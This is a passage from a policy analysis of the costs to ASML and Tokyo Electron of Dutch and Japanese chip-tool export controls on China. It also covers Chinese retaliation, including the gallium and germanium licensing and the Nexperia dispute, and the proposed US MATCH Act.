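The high case is hard to believe, because ASML would have needed to build 25 more immersion machines than the 129 it sold that year. ASML (2026) put its immersion capacity for 2026 at around 130. If capacity was similarly limited in 2024, extra machines for China would have meant fewer for other customers, and the loss would have been much smaller than €2.75 billion. A loss of 1% to 3% of sales seems more likely.

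Even that figure may be too high for 2024 alone. ASML's sales to China grew by €2.9 billion that year. If a third of the increase came from factories buying early for fear of later controls, the controls added about €1 billion to ASML's sales, slightly more than they removed in the middle case. But most of that gain would be temporary, because a factory that buys early needs fewer machines later.

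The estimate would be considerably larger if it included EUV machines. Ten of them at the average 2024 price would have brought in another €1.9 billion. But the Dutch government had been withholding EUV licences since 2019, so those sales were not part of what it gave up in 2023.

A similar calculation for Tokyo Electron would be less reliable, because its listed machines belong to several product lines and little is known about how much of each it sold in China. The American controls had also given it an advantage that ASML lacked by removing its main competitors. If it took over even a few of their orders despite the bar on backfilling, those sales would offset some of its losses.

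### CSIS's study of the toolmakers and their Chinese rivals

The long-run loss is the one that critics of the controls worry about most. Gregory Allen wrote CSIS's 2024 study largely to test their claim that the controls were damaging Western toolmakers and building up Chinese ones. He combined four kinds of evidence:

- Chinese policy documents going back to 2006;
- the Chinese revenue of the world's six largest toolmakers, from their financial reports for 2016 to 2024;
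- China's share of the world equipment market, both as a buyer and as a seller;
- research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers.

The six large companies were Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. The Dutch and Japanese companies' sales, like those of the American companies, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world, both before and after the controls. Chinese toolmakers remained small. In 2023 they supplied 3.2% of the world's equipment by value and 9.6% of what factories in China bought, although the research firm Bernstein put their share in China at about 15%. Nearly all of the equipment they supplied was for making older chips.

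Allen also found that China had set out to replace foreign tools well before the modern controls began in 2018. A 2015 government roadmap called for China to make half of its equipment for 90–32 nm chips before 2020, its own immersion lithography machines before 2025 and its own EUV machines before 2030. Research spending by the eight Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly after 2015. That growth slowed somewhat after 2021, when it should have sped up if the 2022 and 2023 controls had set off a boom.

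He also found that the three American companies' equipment sales in China rose from about 1.1 times the value of US equipment exports to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies were shipping more and more from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Early American controls often applied only to goods leaving American soil, so the companies could legally avoid them by shipping from elsewhere. A toolmaker can therefore report healthy sales while its home country loses production and jobs. There is no sign that this happened with ASML.

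The study offers stronger evidence that the toolmakers' losses were small in the short term than that they will stay small in the long term. Its data stop in 2024, close to the peak of the stockpiling, when sales in China would have looked strong even if factories there were already planning to switch suppliers. Allen also acknowledges that he had to leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries because they don't publish comparable figures. They are among the companies a critic would most want included.

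### Whether the controls helped Chinese toolmakers

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese revenue pays for research that keeps Western companies ahead, and that a ban creates customers for Chinese substitutes.

ASML's accounts offer little support for the argument that lost sales force toolmakers to cut research. The company raised its research spending from €4.3 billion in 2024 to €4.7 billion in 2025, while its sales to China fell. It also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, so it could have absorbed a loss of €1 billion without cutting research. A smaller toolmaker with less money to spare might have to cut it.

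The argument about substitutes is better. YMTC, one of China's most advanced makers of memory chips, began removing American technology from its factories in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it. Washington had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, the year before, and YMTC feared being next. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the removal full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites. Allen accepts that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies more determined to replace foreign tools. But he doubts that a lack of determination was holding them back, and argues that the controls also made it harder to get the foreign parts and expertise they needed.

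Later figures are more worrying for foreign toolmakers. The Japanese research company MIR calculates that Chinese companies supplied 21% by value of the front-end equipment (the tools that build circuits on the wafer) bought in China in 2025, up from 10% in 2021. TrendForce cites a report that Chinese chipmakers must now buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, and that the target for older chips will rise to about 70% by 2027. Huawei has sent engineers to help Chinese toolmakers with research.

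But MIR also found that the Chinese share of back-end equipment, used to test and package finished chips, rose from 19% to 36% over the same period. The Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023 did not cover back-end tools, which suggests that subsidies and purchasing rules would have raised the Chinese share of front-end equipment considerably even without controls. The comparison isn't perfect, because a factory afraid of future controls might replace its foreign packaging tools as well. CSIS makes a similar point about solar panels, which Chinese companies came to dominate even though the United States never restricted the manufacturing equipment.

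The losses are significant but not huge. The industry association SEMI put the Chinese equipment market at $49.3 billion in 2025. If Chinese suppliers had gained 11 percentage points across that whole market since 2021, and the controls had caused a quarter of the gain, the controls would be costing all foreign toolmakers together about $1.4 billion a year. If the controls had caused all of it, the loss would be about $5.4 billion. The evidence from back-end tools favours the lower part of this range.

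Japan is more exposed to this loss than the Netherlands. The Chinese companies Naura and AMEC already make etching machines that compete directly with Tokyo Electron's. TrendForce reports that Naura is mass-producing etching tools for 28 nm chips and that SMIC is testing AMEC's for 14 nm. Tokyo Electron's president, Toshiki Kawai, said the company's advantages in areas like productivity were unchanged. But a consultant at KPMG expected foreign companies' share of the Chinese market to keep falling.

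SMEE had an immersion lithography machine for 28 nm chips in testing by mid-2026, after the 2025 deadline in the government's roadmap. Christophe Fouquet, who succeeded Wennink as ASML's chief executive, says Chinese lithography companies have made no significant progress and does not regard them as a competitive threat, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an interest in reassuring investors, but Chinese factories' continued spending on ASML's machines supports his view.

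The exemption for older immersion machines probably helped ASML here as well. A Chinese factory that can buy a reliable NXT:1980i has little reason to risk using SMEE's first immersion machine. If ASML could sell no immersion machines in China, every factory there would need SMEE to succeed and have a reason to help it. A stricter rule could therefore cost ASML more in the long run than the additional sales it would lose at first.

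### Record sales in 2026

ASML sold a record €11.7 billion of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit was €5.0 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. According to 金融界, ASML forecasts sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion for the fourth quarter, and its customers expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2028. Some have already approached it about orders for 2029 and 2030. The headline of Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) attributes the shortage to demand from AI.

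Tokyo Electron is also growing despite weaker sales in China. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected equipment for advanced chips to make up for the decline there, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). In October 2026 the company forecast that operating profit would rise 87% to ¥1.17 trillion, or $7.4 billion (Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026)).

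A refused export licence costs ASML less when its machines are in short supply. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, but it does not expect the 2027 increase to satisfy demand. While the shortage lasts, it can sell another customer almost any machine it withholds from China, so it mainly loses some time and perhaps a little on the price. The 2023 restrictions on new machines are probably costing ASML very little now.

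Neither government could have counted on this in January 2023, when the AI boom had barely begun. They could only go by their companies' forecasts of little or no effect from the controls, and results since then have been at least as good as forecast.

The 2023 Dutch and Japanese decisions are a precedent for accepting a small loss. ASML's lost sales in 2024 were probably between 1% and 3% of revenue, and Chinese stockpiling may have offset them for a time. The Japanese loss is less certain and could grow, since Chinese companies are advancing fastest in the kinds of tools Japan sells. Much of that competition, however, would have come even without the controls. Neither government has yet had to accept a restriction that made its leading toolmaker shrink. ASML and Tokyo Electron could do without some of their Chinese customers partly because AI developers were driving up demand elsewhere,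 and a training halt would weaken that demand.

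## How China retaliated, and for what

The toolmakers' accounts are a poor measure of R, the damage from retaliation, because China mostly hit other industries. The table lists the main episodes since 2023. Only the first seems to be a response to the 2023 rules.

| When | What China did | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium | American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools |
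| 2024 | Privately threatened Japan with economic retaliation | Further tool controls that Washington wanted from Japan |
| October 2025 | Blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | Dutch intervention in the company |
| January–September 2026 | Restricted exports to Japan and imports of a Japanese chemical | The Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan |

### Gallium and germanium

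On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch regulation appeared, China's commerce ministry announced that from 1 August companies would need a licence to export gallium and germanium. Exporters would have to tell the ministry who would use the metals and how. Both metals are used in chips and other electronics. China produced more than 95% of the world's gallium and 67% of its germanium, according to the South China Morning Post's *China curbs critical metal exports in retaliation for Western restrictions*.

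The ministry defended its rule much as the Dutch and Japanese ministers had defended theirs. A spokeswoman said that it targeted no particular country and was "not a ban on exports", according to NDTV's *China says curbs on chip making metal not aimed at specific country*. China called the Dutch rule "an abuse of export control measures". When Japan's took effect on 23 July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the restrictions "explicitly target China" and that China was "deeply dissatisfied".

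Exports of both metals almost stopped in August and September. In December, China exported 7.3 tonnes of gallium, close to its 2022 monthly average of 7.9, though germanium was recovering more slowly (South China Morning Post, *China’s gallium export volume for December hit highest level since July*). Over the year, gallium exports fell by two-thirds to $8.47 million and germanium exports by 8% to $48.42 million (Nurmamat, *China’s gallium and germanium exports tumble*). China earned about $21 million less from the two metals than in 2022.

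The cost to buyers was probably small too. Zhang (2023), in *China's export restrictions on germanium and gallium shake up global order*, valued China's 2022 exports of the two metals at less than $100 million. Gallium prices rose nearly 20% after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Fires Back at US Sanctions, Officially Restricts Exports of Chipmaking Materials* (2023). If all buyers had paid 20% more for both metals for a year, the extra cost would have been under $20 million.

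That sum leaves out the cost of shortages, which can be far higher than the price of the metal. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a complete Chinese ban on both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. Zhang thought Japan particularly exposed, because many of its companies make compounds from the two metals. But Japan recycles gallium and produces some from zinc ore, and CSIS's *Understanding China's Gallium Sanctions* judged its supply relatively resilient. CSIS suggested that China may have deliberately picked metals that have other suppliers, as a weak signal that would save face without escalating the dispute.

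### Warnings to Tokyo in 2024

Senior Chinese officials repeatedly threatened in meetings with their Japanese counterparts to retaliate if Japan tightened its tool controls further, according to unnamed sources cited in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024).

The report does not say that the Chinese officials named a target. The fear about critical minerals came from Toyota, which privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off materials needed to make cars. China had set a precedent in 2010, when it suspended rare earth exports to Japan after a clash in disputed waters.

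The warning did Japan no direct harm, but it is the clearest reported link between chipmaking tools and Chinese retaliation. It concerned a further restriction, which suggests that Beijing had more or less resigned itself to the 2023 list. It also shows that the companies facing retaliation need not be the ones losing sales. Under a stricter rule, Tokyo Electron would lose customers, and China might retaliate by cutting off Toyota's minerals. Toyota is among Japan's most important companies and has invested in TSMC's Japanese chip complex, so the government had to satisfy both companies.

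### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. A Chinese company, Wingtech, has owned it since 2019. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended such listings to majority-owned subsidiaries under the "Affiliates Rule". According to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025), American officials had reportedly told the Dutch by June that Nexperia would be spared only if it replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and separated itself further from Wingtech.

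On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said serious governance failings at the company threatened Europe's supply of chips and know-how. The order was "not directed at other companies, the sector, or other countries", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares with a trustee. Wingtech had now lost control of Nexperia. Morgan Lewis attributes the transfer of Wingtech's voting rights to the minister's order, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) attributes the transfer of shares to the court and says the government played no part in it.

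China responded by barring Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan (Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026), so the ban affected carmakers within weeks. Volkswagen uses around 2,000 Nexperia chips in each vehicle, and an industry association said some manufacturers had only a few days' supply left (Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*). Honda shut down facilities in Mexico (CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*).

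Washington and Beijing did much to end the export ban by reaching a trade deal. China began granting exemptions on 1 November, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Spat Eases as Chip Flows Open Door to Dutch Retreat* (2025) cited unnamed people who said the Dutch were ready to shelve the order. Karremans suspended it on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2025) welcomed the suspension as a first step but said it did not address the root cause.

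The court's measures remained in place and the dispute continued. Wingtech has begun arbitration, seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Both figures are claims, not measured losses. Nexperia has in effect split in two. In November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines that Wingtech puts at up to €300 million in total (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

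Techzine cites a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that China published the names of six Dutch intelligence officers through a website in Hungary, which may also have been a reprisal.

MOFCOM blamed the dispute on the Dutch order and the court ruling, and did not mention ASML or chipmaking tools. CSIS thinks that American pressure over the Affiliates Rule, a US export rule, helped bring about the Dutch intervention, though Karremans told parliament that there had been no American pressure. Even if CSIS is right, that pressure concerned a rule about Chinese-owned companies and came two years after the Dutch restricted ASML's machines.

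### Japan and Taiwan, 2025–2026

In November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, Japan's new prime minister, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might justify a military response. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and again banned Japanese seafood, according to ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026).

On 6 January 2026, China banned exports to Japan of any dual-use item that could strengthen the Japanese military. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* notes that China had mostly used such controls in trade disputes, but now tied them to Taiwan. The ban could cover gallium and germanium. Jennings and Nurmamat found in customs data that China shipped Japan neither metal in January or February, after selling it 8,007 kg of gallium and 400 kg of germanium in the same months of 2025. China's sales of rare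 earth magnets to Japan rose over the same period. In May, China shipped Japan 6,000 kg of gallium, about six weeks' supply at the 2025 rate, but still no germanium (Asian Metal's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after four-month hiatus* (2026)).

China also began to name individual organisations. It listed 40 in February and, on 29 June, another 40:

- Twenty went on a control list, which forbids anyone, Chinese or foreign, to sell them dual-use goods made in China. They include several divisions of Mitsubishi Corporation.
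- Twenty went on a watch list, which requires Chinese exporters to obtain special licences, assess the risks and promise in writing that the goods will not serve military purposes. They include divisions of Fujitsu and Komatsu.

The commerce ministry accused them all of contributing to Japan's "remilitarization", according to ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026).

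Under a measure of 8 September, companies in China that import dichlorosilane from Japan must pay customs a cash deposit of up to 99.2%. Chipmakers use this chemical to form thin films on wafers, and Japan leads in the purest grades. Officially, the deposits are a provisional remedy for dumping, meaning sales at unfairly low prices. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) places the dumping investigation among China's other measures against Japan since Takaichi's remarks, though the deposits are the easiest of these to mistake for revenge over chip controls. The deposits raise costs for Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that Beijing was willing to accept some damage at home.

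An American congressional commission likewise described a Chinese pressure campaign in response to Takaichi's words (*China Diversifying Pressure on Japan over Taiwan*, 2026). China might have chosen a chip chemical partly because of older grievances about chips, but nobody has produced evidence of that. None of the 2026 measures should be counted as retaliation for Japan's 2023 list.

### How much to attribute to the 2023 rules

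The timing of China's licensing rules for the metals suggests that China was responding to the Dutch rules. So does a *China Daily* editorial, which suggested that critics ask the Netherlands why it had put chip-related products on its own control list (the editorial is quoted in a news report circulated by Missouri S&T, an American university). CSIS thought it likely that China was responding to the US, Dutch and Japanese governments. China probably did not draft a licensing system in one weekend, but the Dutch had announced their plans in March, so Beijing had time to prepare its measure and choose the date.

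China's licensing suggests that the United States was its main target. Exports to Japan, Germany and South Korea resumed, while direct gallium exports to the United States fell to zero, according to Sinolytics, a consultancy. The 2023 rules therefore explain only part of China's measure, which disrupted Japan's supply for some months and did little documented harm to the Netherlands. A reasonable guess is that the two countries together lost tens of millions of euros from it. ASML alone probably lost hundreds of millions in sales in 2024 because of the export controls themselves.

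Secrecy and neutral wording probably explain little of China's mild response. The deal leaked at once, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Japan's neutral wording outright. At most, the wording let Beijing protest without having to answer a public accusation.

The Dutch government described the Nexperia order in equally neutral terms, and China retaliated anyway. But that order had taken something from a Chinese owner, whereas the 2023 rules only withheld a small number of future sales. China could still buy ASML's older immersion machines and, under licences that ran until the end of 2023, its newer ones. A harsh response might have led the Dutch government to revoke those licences early. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the South China Morning Post that cutting off the metals would also have hurt China.

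The carve-outs probably did more than the secrecy to limit China's retaliation. They also reduced lost sales, so a restriction without them would probably lead to more of both.

### The risk of another restriction

Both governments decided in January 2023 based on the retaliation they expected, which may have been worse than what they got. Most of the evidence they have gained since is discouraging. R is roughly the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage. The hypothetical country in the first section put R at €1 billion, which is also the figure for a one-in-ten chance of a €10 billion stoppage. The Nexperia ban made such a stoppage much easier to imagine.

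The dispute showed the Dutch that China could cut off a supply of cheap parts almost at once, and that carmakers across Europe, as well as Beijing, would press them to settle. The Dutch government has since tried to ease tensions, sending a trade mission to Beijing in July 2026 to manage the disputes over Nexperia and ASML (Lee (2026), in *Netherlands presses China talks on Nexperia and ASML trade frictions*). According to China's commerce ministry, the two governments agreed to help the companies settle the Nexperia dispute through consultation (Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*).

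Japan has more to lose. It bought 63% of its imported rare earth metals from China in 2024, despite fifteen years of work to find other suppliers, and Suzuki had to suspend production of its Swift car in 2025 when China restricted exports. In April 2026, China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single set of supply-chain regulations. CSIS expects China to use them if the MATCH Act becomes law.

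American backing looks less certain as well. Washington helped restart Nexperia's chip shipments, but through its own deal with China, which also suspended the rule behind much of the trouble. Japan got less help. It was "left feeling betrayed" by lukewarm American support after Takaichi's remarks, according to analysts and former US officials cited in *China’s pressure campaign tests Trump’s commitment to Japan* (Magnier, 2026). *China-US Ties Steady, While Japan Breaks a Sweat* (富博, 2026), published on a Chinese state news site, mocked Takaichi for seeking Trump's reassurance in New York the day before he welcomed Xi Jinping to the White House.

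These doubts make an American promise of help against China, part of A, worth less to Japan. They may also raise R, if Beijing expects Washington to stand aside. But they do not make it safe to refuse an American request. Le-Thu (2026) argues in *The Allies Who Cannot Afford to Quit America* that American support is still the best deterrent Asian allies have against Chinese dominance, even though they fear antagonising Trump. Japan could therefore lose more by agreeing to a new restriction, with no fall in P, the penalty for refusing.

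## How both governments answered later and larger requests

Since 2023 the Netherlands and Japan have tightened their controls several times, and the United States has kept asking for more. Both governments accepted additions that cost their companies little. The Dutch government has openly fought the most expensive request, the MATCH Act of 2026, while the Japanese government has said little about it in public. The table lists the Dutch decisions in order of the annual ASML sales they put at risk.

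| Restriction | ASML sales at risk | Dutch answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch licences for older immersion machines, September 2024 | Little | Adopted |
| Dutch licences for some measuring and inspection tools, April 2025 | Little | Adopted |
| Limits on servicing, requested since 2024 | Up to about €1.4 billion | Licences for some parts and software, no general ban |
| MATCH Act, proposed April 2026 | About €4 billion to €9 billion | Opposed |

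### The small additions of 2024 and 2025

The Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i took effect on 7 September 2024, one day after the government announced it. Chinese customers therefore had only a day's notice, compared with the months they had used to stockpile in 2023. ASML called the change technical and did not expect it to affect its financial outlook.

In January 2025 the Dutch government announced that exporting certain measuring and inspection equipment would also require a licence from 1 April. Factories use these tools to find out why chips are failing, so the tools matter most to a factory struggling with a difficult process. ASML again expected no additional effect on its business. The announcement came about six weeks after Washington exempted the Netherlands from its new foreign direct product rule. The Dutch may have been doing what Washington expected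 of them when it granted the exemption, though neither government has described it as an exchange.

Japan also extended its list. In April 2024 METI announced licence requirements for four more technologies, including scanning electron microscopes for analysing chips and the know-how for a new transistor design called gate-all-around. In January 2025 it proposed controls on more than ten further chip-related items, and China's commerce ministry objected.

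These decisions show that both governments were willing to keep adding items after the first agreement. They are weak evidence of how much either would give up, because the additions required little sacrifice.

### The request to restrict servicing

Lithography machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing gradually disables the machines already in China, while a ban on sales only keeps out new ones. Servicing bans therefore matter more each year that China stockpiles machines. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an anonymous online guide to the MATCH Act, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that China's immersion machines would degrade significantly within about a year without ASML's servicing.

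Servicing is also harder for a toolmaker to give up than a new sale. ASML can sell a withheld machine to someone else while machines are scarce, but it can't move a maintenance contract for a machine in Shanghai to a customer in Taiwan. Withdrawing support would also break a commitment to a customer who has already paid, which might make other customers doubt ASML's commitments to them.

The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said in August 2024 that his government would explicitly weigh ASML's economic interests in talks on further restrictions. The following week, the government extended its licence requirement to parts and software for the older immersion machines, but it did not ban servicing in general.

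The United States made the same request of Japan in 2024, and China privately threatened to retaliate if Japan agreed. Japan has not announced a general ban on servicing either.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would give allies a deadline. The version that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has four steps:

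1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the machines and the Chinese factories it covers.
2. They start pressing allied governments at once to adopt matching controls, and brief Congress within 90 days on progress and on incentives that might help.
3. By day 150, they certify that every allied country that makes the listed machines has adopted the controls, or name the countries that have not.
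4. If any country has not, they apply American controls to the machines it exports.

One of the bill's two kinds of control applies to all of China and covers particular machines, including all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That wording rules out an overlay limit like the one the Dutch set in 2023. Existing factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries would be exempt.

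The other control would bar sales of almost anything to particular buyers. These are Chinese factories making advanced chips, the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, and Chinese toolmakers, together with their affiliates and research partners. SMIC might therefore be unable to buy a dry lithography machine that an ordinary Chinese factory could still order.

An ally could not easily avoid the bill by removing American parts, because the bill covers any foreign machine that contains any controlled American content, or even a single chip presumed to come from American technology or equipment.

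An ally could escape the American controls by adopting its own. The United States could then lift its rules for machines from that country, but would have to restore them within 60 days if it decided that the ally had materially weakened its controls. The House committee's version explicitly covers cases where officials weaken the controls through how they handle licences. Even if the Netherlands complied with the bill, American officials could still check how strictly it reviewed applications.

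On a literal reading, one ally could also be hurt by another's refusal. The requirement for an American servicing licence takes effect unless every allied supplier country complies, and it covers even machines from countries that did comply. If Japan declined and the Netherlands agreed, ASML might still need American permission to repair a machine in a covered Chinese factory, at least until Washington lifted the rule for the Netherlands.

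### The House committee's version and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). This is the latest known vote on the bill itself. The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered by the bill's Republican sponsor, Michael Baumgartner. It also adopted another of his amendments by voice vote, so the final committee text may differ from the substitute.

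The substitute confirms the longer, 240-day deadline. The table compares it with the April bill and the version that lawmakers were attaching to the annual defence bill in December, as described in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

| | Bill introduced in April | Committee substitute | December package, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
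| Extension | One, up to 90 days | One, up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Sales to covered factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Restricted |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required, with no stated policy of denial | American permission required, no outright ban |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Not reported |

Under either House text, officials could grant the extension only if an ally was already taking concrete, verifiable steps towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. An allied government could use the extension to finish drafting a rule, but not to keep negotiating over whether to have one.

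The committee version is narrower in other ways. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, although the general description would still cover any of their factories that make advanced chips. It also drops the clause covering partners in joint ventures and research. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The substitute still covers immersion lithography by citing an entry in the American control list while disregarding one of that entry's parameters, apparently the overlay limit.

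Lawmakers have since tried to pass the measure as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Baumgartner offered his text for the House version in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days but allowed officials to submit their certifications about allies to Congress confidentially. That could make it a little easier for an ally to comply without publicizing it to Beijing.

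The House passed its defence bill in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). A vote on a $1.15 trillion bill is weak evidence of members' views on chipmaking tools. The same month, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the final act, and Beijing protested that American chip curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

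On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Negotiators were still preparing to release the package on 4 December, so the third column of the table rests on press reports and the details could change. Neither chamber had voted on it.

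### Sales at risk

ASML expects about €8.9 billion of sales in China in 2026. If servicing and upgrades stay at their 2025 level of about €1.4 billion, machines account for the other €7.5 billion. Immersion machines made up at least 57% of ASML's machine sales in China in 2024. At the same share, immersion sales there in 2026 would be €4.3 billion.

| If ASML could no longer sell in China | Sales at risk in 2026 | Share of ASML's total sales |
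|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | €4.3 billion | 10% |
| Any machines | €7.5 billion | 17% |
| Any machines or servicing | €8.9 billion | 20% |

These are upper limits on ASML's losses, because foreign-owned factories in China could keep buying, and ASML could sell most of the cancelled immersion machines elsewhere while they are scarce. But even the loss in the first row is several times the 1% to 3% of sales that the 2023 restrictions probably cost ASML in 2024.

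Which row applies would depend largely on which machines American officials put on the list. Besides the machines it names, the bill covers any type that no Chinese company makes in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. That could include ASML's more advanced dry machines as well as its immersion machines, because SMEE is so far behind ASML. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell. The bill does not require that outcome, but it would let officials come close to it.

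Tokyo Electron may fare better under the same test. Chinese companies already compete with it in etching, so officials might conclude that etching machines are not worth controlling across all of China. Tokyo Electron would still lose its sales to the covered factories, and it depends more on China than ASML does. Any estimate of that loss would be a guess without figures for how much of its Chinese business comes from those factories.

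### Why the Dutch are fighting before the bill passes

In the acceptance condition, the penalty for refusing, P, grows as Washington becomes more likely to impose its own rule. American officials have always been free to wait before imposing one, but the MATCH Act would remove most of that discretion. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law, which would make the American position almost impossible to change.

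If Washington is certain to act, and its rule would cost the same sales as a Dutch one, the loss appears on both sides of the condition:

**L + R < V + A + L + other penalties**

The two Ls cancel. The security benefit V drops out too, because the Netherlands would get it whichever government imposed the rule. That leaves

**R < A + other penalties**

where R is now only the extra retaliation for adopting the rule itself, and A includes the value of keeping licensing decisions in The Hague. After the bill becomes law, a loss of €4 billion and a loss of €9 billion lead to the same choice.

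A government that cares about the loss therefore has to stop or weaken the bill in Congress. If that fails, it may still comply. The Dutch have campaigned hard, which is good evidence that they consider the loss large, but not that they would refuse to adopt the controls once the deadline started running.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the MATCH Act claim that restricting chipmaking machines is the best way to stop China from making advanced AI chips. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," committee chair Brian Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He added that China would probably need years to change that.

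Mast's claim does not account for the immersion machines that Chinese factories already own. A ban on new sales would leave those machines running, which is the best argument for the servicing provisions.

Supporters also argue that the existing controls have gaps. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said the legislation would make it harder for the Chinese Communist Party to exploit those gaps, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The committee had recommended the MATCH Act in a report on how China buys and steals chip technology. China's heavy spending on ASML's immersion machines in 2024 supports the claim that the controls have gaps.

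Fairness is another argument, because American toolmakers still face wider restrictions than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The sponsors want a "level global playing field", and the committee text partly guarantees one by forbidding officials from using the waiver in a way that would leave allied controls weaker in practice or harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies.

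This argument is reasonable, but it addresses a complaint from American companies more than a military threat. That may explain some of the Dutch suspicion. The anonymous guide quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that American pressure was mostly economically motivated and that the national security case was getting harder to make.

The sponsors can fairly reply that the bill starts with diplomacy. Officials would have to negotiate from the first day and report on possible incentives, and an ally that adopted equivalent controls could keep its own licensing system. The bill would also protect ASML and Tokyo Electron from future competitors by keeping Western parts away from Chinese toolmakers. A fixed deadline is useful because Chinese factories stockpile during long negotiations.

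Support for these aims is bipartisan. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three export control measures in the defence package, according to Faisal.

### The Dutch answer from June to December

The Dutch government first lobbied quietly. By 24 June, cabinet members were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, and Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

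The Dutch government's language hardened in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico on 18 November that each country should set its own export rules, and that measures reaching across borders were unacceptable between partners. Stanciuc reports that the ministry worried most about this cross-border reach. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives economic risks to ASML as a second reason for the objection in its summary of the Dutch position.

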